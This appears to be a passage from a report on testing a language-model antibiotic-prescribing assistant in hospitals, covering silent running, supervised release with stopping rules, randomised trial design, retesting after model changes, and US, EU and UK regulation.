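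The researchers scored both sets of prescriptions against rules for three groups of antibiotics that hospitals try to limit: carbapenems, drugs that cover *Pseudomonas*, and drugs that cover MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. A prescription broke a rule if it included one of these drugs and the record showed neither severe illness nor a risk of resistant bacteria.

| | Model broke a rule | Model broke no rule |
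|---|---|---|
| Doctors broke a rule | 8 | 76 |
| Doctors broke no rule | 16 | 393 |

The doctors broke a rule in 84 admissions (17.0%) and the model in 24 (4.9%). However, the rules penalise only overuse, so a program that recommended amoxicillin for every patient, or no antibiotic at all, would have a perfect score. The model recommended no antibiotic for five patients whom the doctors had treated.

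Laboratory results allow a partial check, because for 158 admissions the hospital had grown a bacterium and tested drugs against it. The model's choice would have worked in 110 of these (70%) and the doctors' choice in 97 (61%), so the model's better score did not seem to come from choosing weaker treatment. But doctors don't take cultures from everyone, and the other 335 patients may have been different. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a review, describes a similar check of *personalized antibiograms*, an older form of software that predicts resistance from a patient's record. It reports that the software's choices would have covered 85.9% of infections at Stanford, compared with 84.3% for clinicians, while narrowing 69% of prescriptions for one very broad combination.

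The comparison was also unfair to the doctors in some ways. The preprint of *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* treated anything missing from the record as absent. A doctor who gave a carbapenem to a grey, sweating patient was counted as breaking the rule if nobody had written down how ill the patient looked. The model may also have received some information that was added to the record after the doctor had prescribed.

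Antonie and colleagues call their design "shadow mode", but they ran it on stored cases, some from admissions years earlier, and one investigator had copied the facts out of each record by hand. The study therefore could not show whether the hospital's computers would deliver those facts to a model while a patient was being treated. The researchers propose live silent running as the next step.

### Silent running

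In silent running, the assistant receives live data and produces advice for current patients, but their clinicians don't see it. Data problems can be severe enough to make a good model useless. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random infant with a blockage above one without) fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent running, which is no better than tossing a coin.

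The researchers traced the drop to a change in the image format and to differences in the infants' ages and in which kidney was affected. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further rounds of silent running. That model read medical images, but a language model could fail the same way if the laboratory changed the unit for kidney function or a software update renamed the allergy field.

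Over eight weeks, the invented hospital would treat about 1,500 patients with infections. Ordinary software can check every answer against the formulary and confirm that the assistant received each patient's allergies, kidney function and current medicines. Clinicians can't read all 1,500 answers, but they could read a random 300, plus every case in which the assistant recommends a drug the patient is allergic to, exceeds a dose limit, or withholds antibiotics from a patient whose doctor prescribed them. Reading only the answers that differ from the doctor's prescription would hardly reduce the reading, because in Bucharest the model and the doctors had no drug in common in 70% of admissions.

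Some answers are easier to judge after a few days, when the laboratory has often identified the bacterium and reviewers can check whether the drug the assistant recommended would have worked. Schinkel, Reijers, van der Zaag and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol of this kind for a tool that advises on blood cultures. The protocol uses routinely collected data to assess possible harm to each patient, and the result helps decide whether to go ahead. An NHS team did something similar with software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team first ran the software silently, then used the results to choose its settings and prepare the safety documents.

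The hospital also has to decide what to do if the hidden advice is right and the doctor is wrong. At Penda, a patient in the comparison group died after the tool had raised red alerts that the clinician could not see. A pharmacist could read the most serious alerts within the hour and call the ward if a patient is in danger. These calls would slightly distort the comparison between the assistant and the doctors, but doing nothing would be hard to defend.

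### A small supervised release

In the next stage, a few doctors see the model's advice, and a pharmacist checks each prescription before the patient receives the first dose. If an emergency means the dose can't wait, the pharmacist checks the prescription straight afterwards.

The software should log the advice, whether the doctor opened it, and what the doctor then prescribed. With these logs, the safety group can separate good advice that doctors ignored from bad advice that they followed. The group should also measure how long users take to complete a task. CHAI, an American coalition on health AI, recommends this measure in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*.

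Stopping rules need to be in writing before the release starts, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to continue. Some events should stop it immediately, such as a serious injury to which the advice contributed. For less serious problems, the hospital can choose a number in advance. Suppose it will accept harmful advice for up to 2% of patients, which would be about four in the first 200. If it stops at the ninth case:

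- An assistant with a true rate of 2% has about a 2% chance of being stopped by bad luck.
- An assistant with a true rate of 7.8%, the rate in Penda's 2024 records, has about a 98% chance of being stopped, on average after some 115 patients.

The hospital should count harmful recommendations even if the doctor or pharmacist caught them. If it counted only injuries, it would react far too late and give the assistant credit for the pharmacist's work.

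### Falling use in an emergency department

Doctors can also stop using a system that gives good advice. Shaked combines several language models to advise doctors on emergency patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week pilot of Shaked published in Nature Medicine. The hospital gave Shaked to one of two parallel emergency units, and the study covered 1,138 patients in total.

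Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use of the system fell from 68% to 30%, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less with it, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

The safety results are good for a pilot, but they don't rule out rare harms, especially because only some of the 1,138 patients were in the unit with Shaked, and doctors there often didn't open it.

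Yesil blames tiredness for the fall in use. Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open Shaked by 28%. If a doctor had a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the chance six hours later would be about 17%. This explains why use was lower late in the day, but not why it was lower in the fourth week than in the first, unless shifts had become longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that even appropriate advice rarely added to what they had already thought of. Doctors did keep using the system for some decisions, and their odds of opening it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

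A simulation would probably have missed this. In *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)*, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) calculated from a simulation that using the assistant instead of PDF guidelines would prevent one prescribing error for every 1.9 clinicians. The clinicians were taking part in a test rather than working late into a night shift.

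The developers claim much larger benefits for Shaked than the pilot supports. *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports their claim that, in six months at Rambam hospital in Haifa, it shortened the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The system may have improved since the pilot, or these measures may differ from the pilot's. But if the developers only compared the months before and after its introduction, extra staff or a quieter season could have produced the same figures, an error that the pilot's second unit guards against.

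If doctors stop using the system for many patients, the hospital should find out why before starting a larger trial. Suppose use falls from 68% of patients to 30%, and the system helps equally whenever a doctor opens it. Its average effect over all patients would fall by more than half, and a trial would need about five times as many patients to detect it.

### Randomised trials

A pilot has too few bad outcomes to show whether patients recover better. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge a medical AI system by patients' outcomes, like any other intervention. Silent running can measure something related to the outcome, such as whether the recommended drug would have killed the bacterium, but measuring the outcome itself requires comparing patients treated with and without the system.

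Randomising individual patients is awkward because a doctor who sees the assistant's advice for one patient may remember it for the next, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers can instead randomise doctors, as in the Kenyan trial, or whole wards. Antonie and colleagues suggest randomising groups or using a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards start without the assistant and switch to it in random order. Managers tend to like this design because every ward eventually gets the assistant. However, more patients are treated with the assistant in the later months, so the analysis has to separate its effect from winter flu and other changes over time.

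A single hospital would struggle to enrol enough patients for a trial. Suppose the first antibiotic fails in 10% of patients, and the assistant might lower this to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the hospital randomised wards of 200 patients each instead of individual patients, it would need roughly three times as many, even if outcomes within a ward were only slightly correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.01). That is about 19,000 patients in total, or nearly two years of the hospital's infections, and the vendor would have replaced the model by then.

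Most hospitals will therefore have to join a trial with others or rely on one run elsewhere. Such a trial can show that a kind of tool helps patients, but not that the tool follows a particular hospital's protocol, so each hospital still needs silent running and a supervised release.

An independent committee should review the results during the trial, without the researchers or the vendor in the room. Repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If the committee looked five times and stopped whenever p fell below 0.05, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a tool that makes no difference. Committees therefore usually require much stronger evidence, such as p below 0.001, to stop early for benefit. They can reasonably stop for harm on weaker evidence, because injuring people is worse than delaying a useful tool.

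### Retesting after a change

All of these results apply to one version of the assistant in one set of conditions. In their preprint, the Bucharest researchers note that a model's output depends on its version and prompt, and they call for version control and regular updates to the local resistance data. Small changes can have effects far from where anyone would look:

| What changes | What can go wrong | Cases to add |
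|---|---|---|
| The model | Answers change on any subject, including ones the old model handled well | New random cases, followed by two weeks of silent running |
| The prompt | An instruction written for some patients affects others | Patients to whom the instruction applies, and similar ones to whom it doesn't |
| The protocol or a national guideline | The search returns the old version, or pages from both | Patients just above and just below each changed threshold |
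| The formulary | The assistant recommends a withdrawn drug, or ignores a new condition | Patients who would normally have received that drug |

After any change, the minimal retest should start with a fixed set of stored cases that covers the main infections and known dangers such as weak kidneys, allergies and pregnancy. Staff run the old and new versions on these cases and compare the answers one by one, because total scores can hide new errors. If both versions get 270 of 300 cases right, the new one may have corrected 15 mistakes and introduced 15 others, one of which could be a fatal overdose.

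The formulary program can check all the answers overnight, and clinicians need to read only those whose advice has changed. If 30 have changed and two clinicians each spend four minutes on every one, the reading takes four hours of clinicians' time in total. Any new harmful answer should block the update until someone has explained and fixed it, even if the average score has improved. The hospital should keep the previous version ready so it can switch back the same day.

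A shortage can change the formulary within hours, which leaves no time for even a short silent run. The hospital can prepare by keeping the list of available drugs in a database and having ordinary software check every answer against it. When a drug becomes unavailable, staff update the list and test about ten cases that involve that drug, without changing the model.

Vendors can also change a model without telling anyone. The contract should require notice of each change, and staff could run 50 stored cases every week to detect unannounced changes.

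### What regulators require

American law exempts some clinical decision support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must work with ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also advise health professionals, not patients, and let those professionals review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026 is more relaxed than before about software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

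An infection assistant that displays the relevant page of the protocol might qualify. A system with the surgical model's 45% citation accuracy would have a much weaker case, because a doctor who checked its sources would often find them wrong. Emergency software may not qualify either, since its users have little time to review anything. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises that, before a silent evaluation begins, an American ethics board has to consider whether the system is a medical device.

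The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no such exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that provides information for treatment decisions normally belongs at least in class IIa, which requires an outside body to check the manufacturer's evidence. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. In Great Britain, whether software is a device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also depends on its intended purpose. The British regulator's guidance generally counts software that works out advice for a particular patient as a device, but not software that only displays reference material.

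None of these laws requires a manufacturer to test its product against an individual hospital's protocol or formulary. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it will require the data used to train and test high-risk systems to reflect the geographical and clinical setting where people will use them, as far as the intended purpose demands. This duty does not yet apply to medical devices, and when it does, a manufacturer could probably meet it with data from several typical hospitals. Epstein's proposed standard for Australia would go further, but only for national rules.

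In England, hospitals share responsibility for the safety of the health software they introduce. The NHS standard DCB0160 requires them to identify the software's hazards, reduce them and record the reasoning in a safety case. The NHS chest X-ray team used its results from silent running for this purpose. The standard doesn't require a test against the local protocol, but without such a test, a hospital that lists "advice contradicts our protocol" as a hazard would struggle to show that it had controlled the risk.
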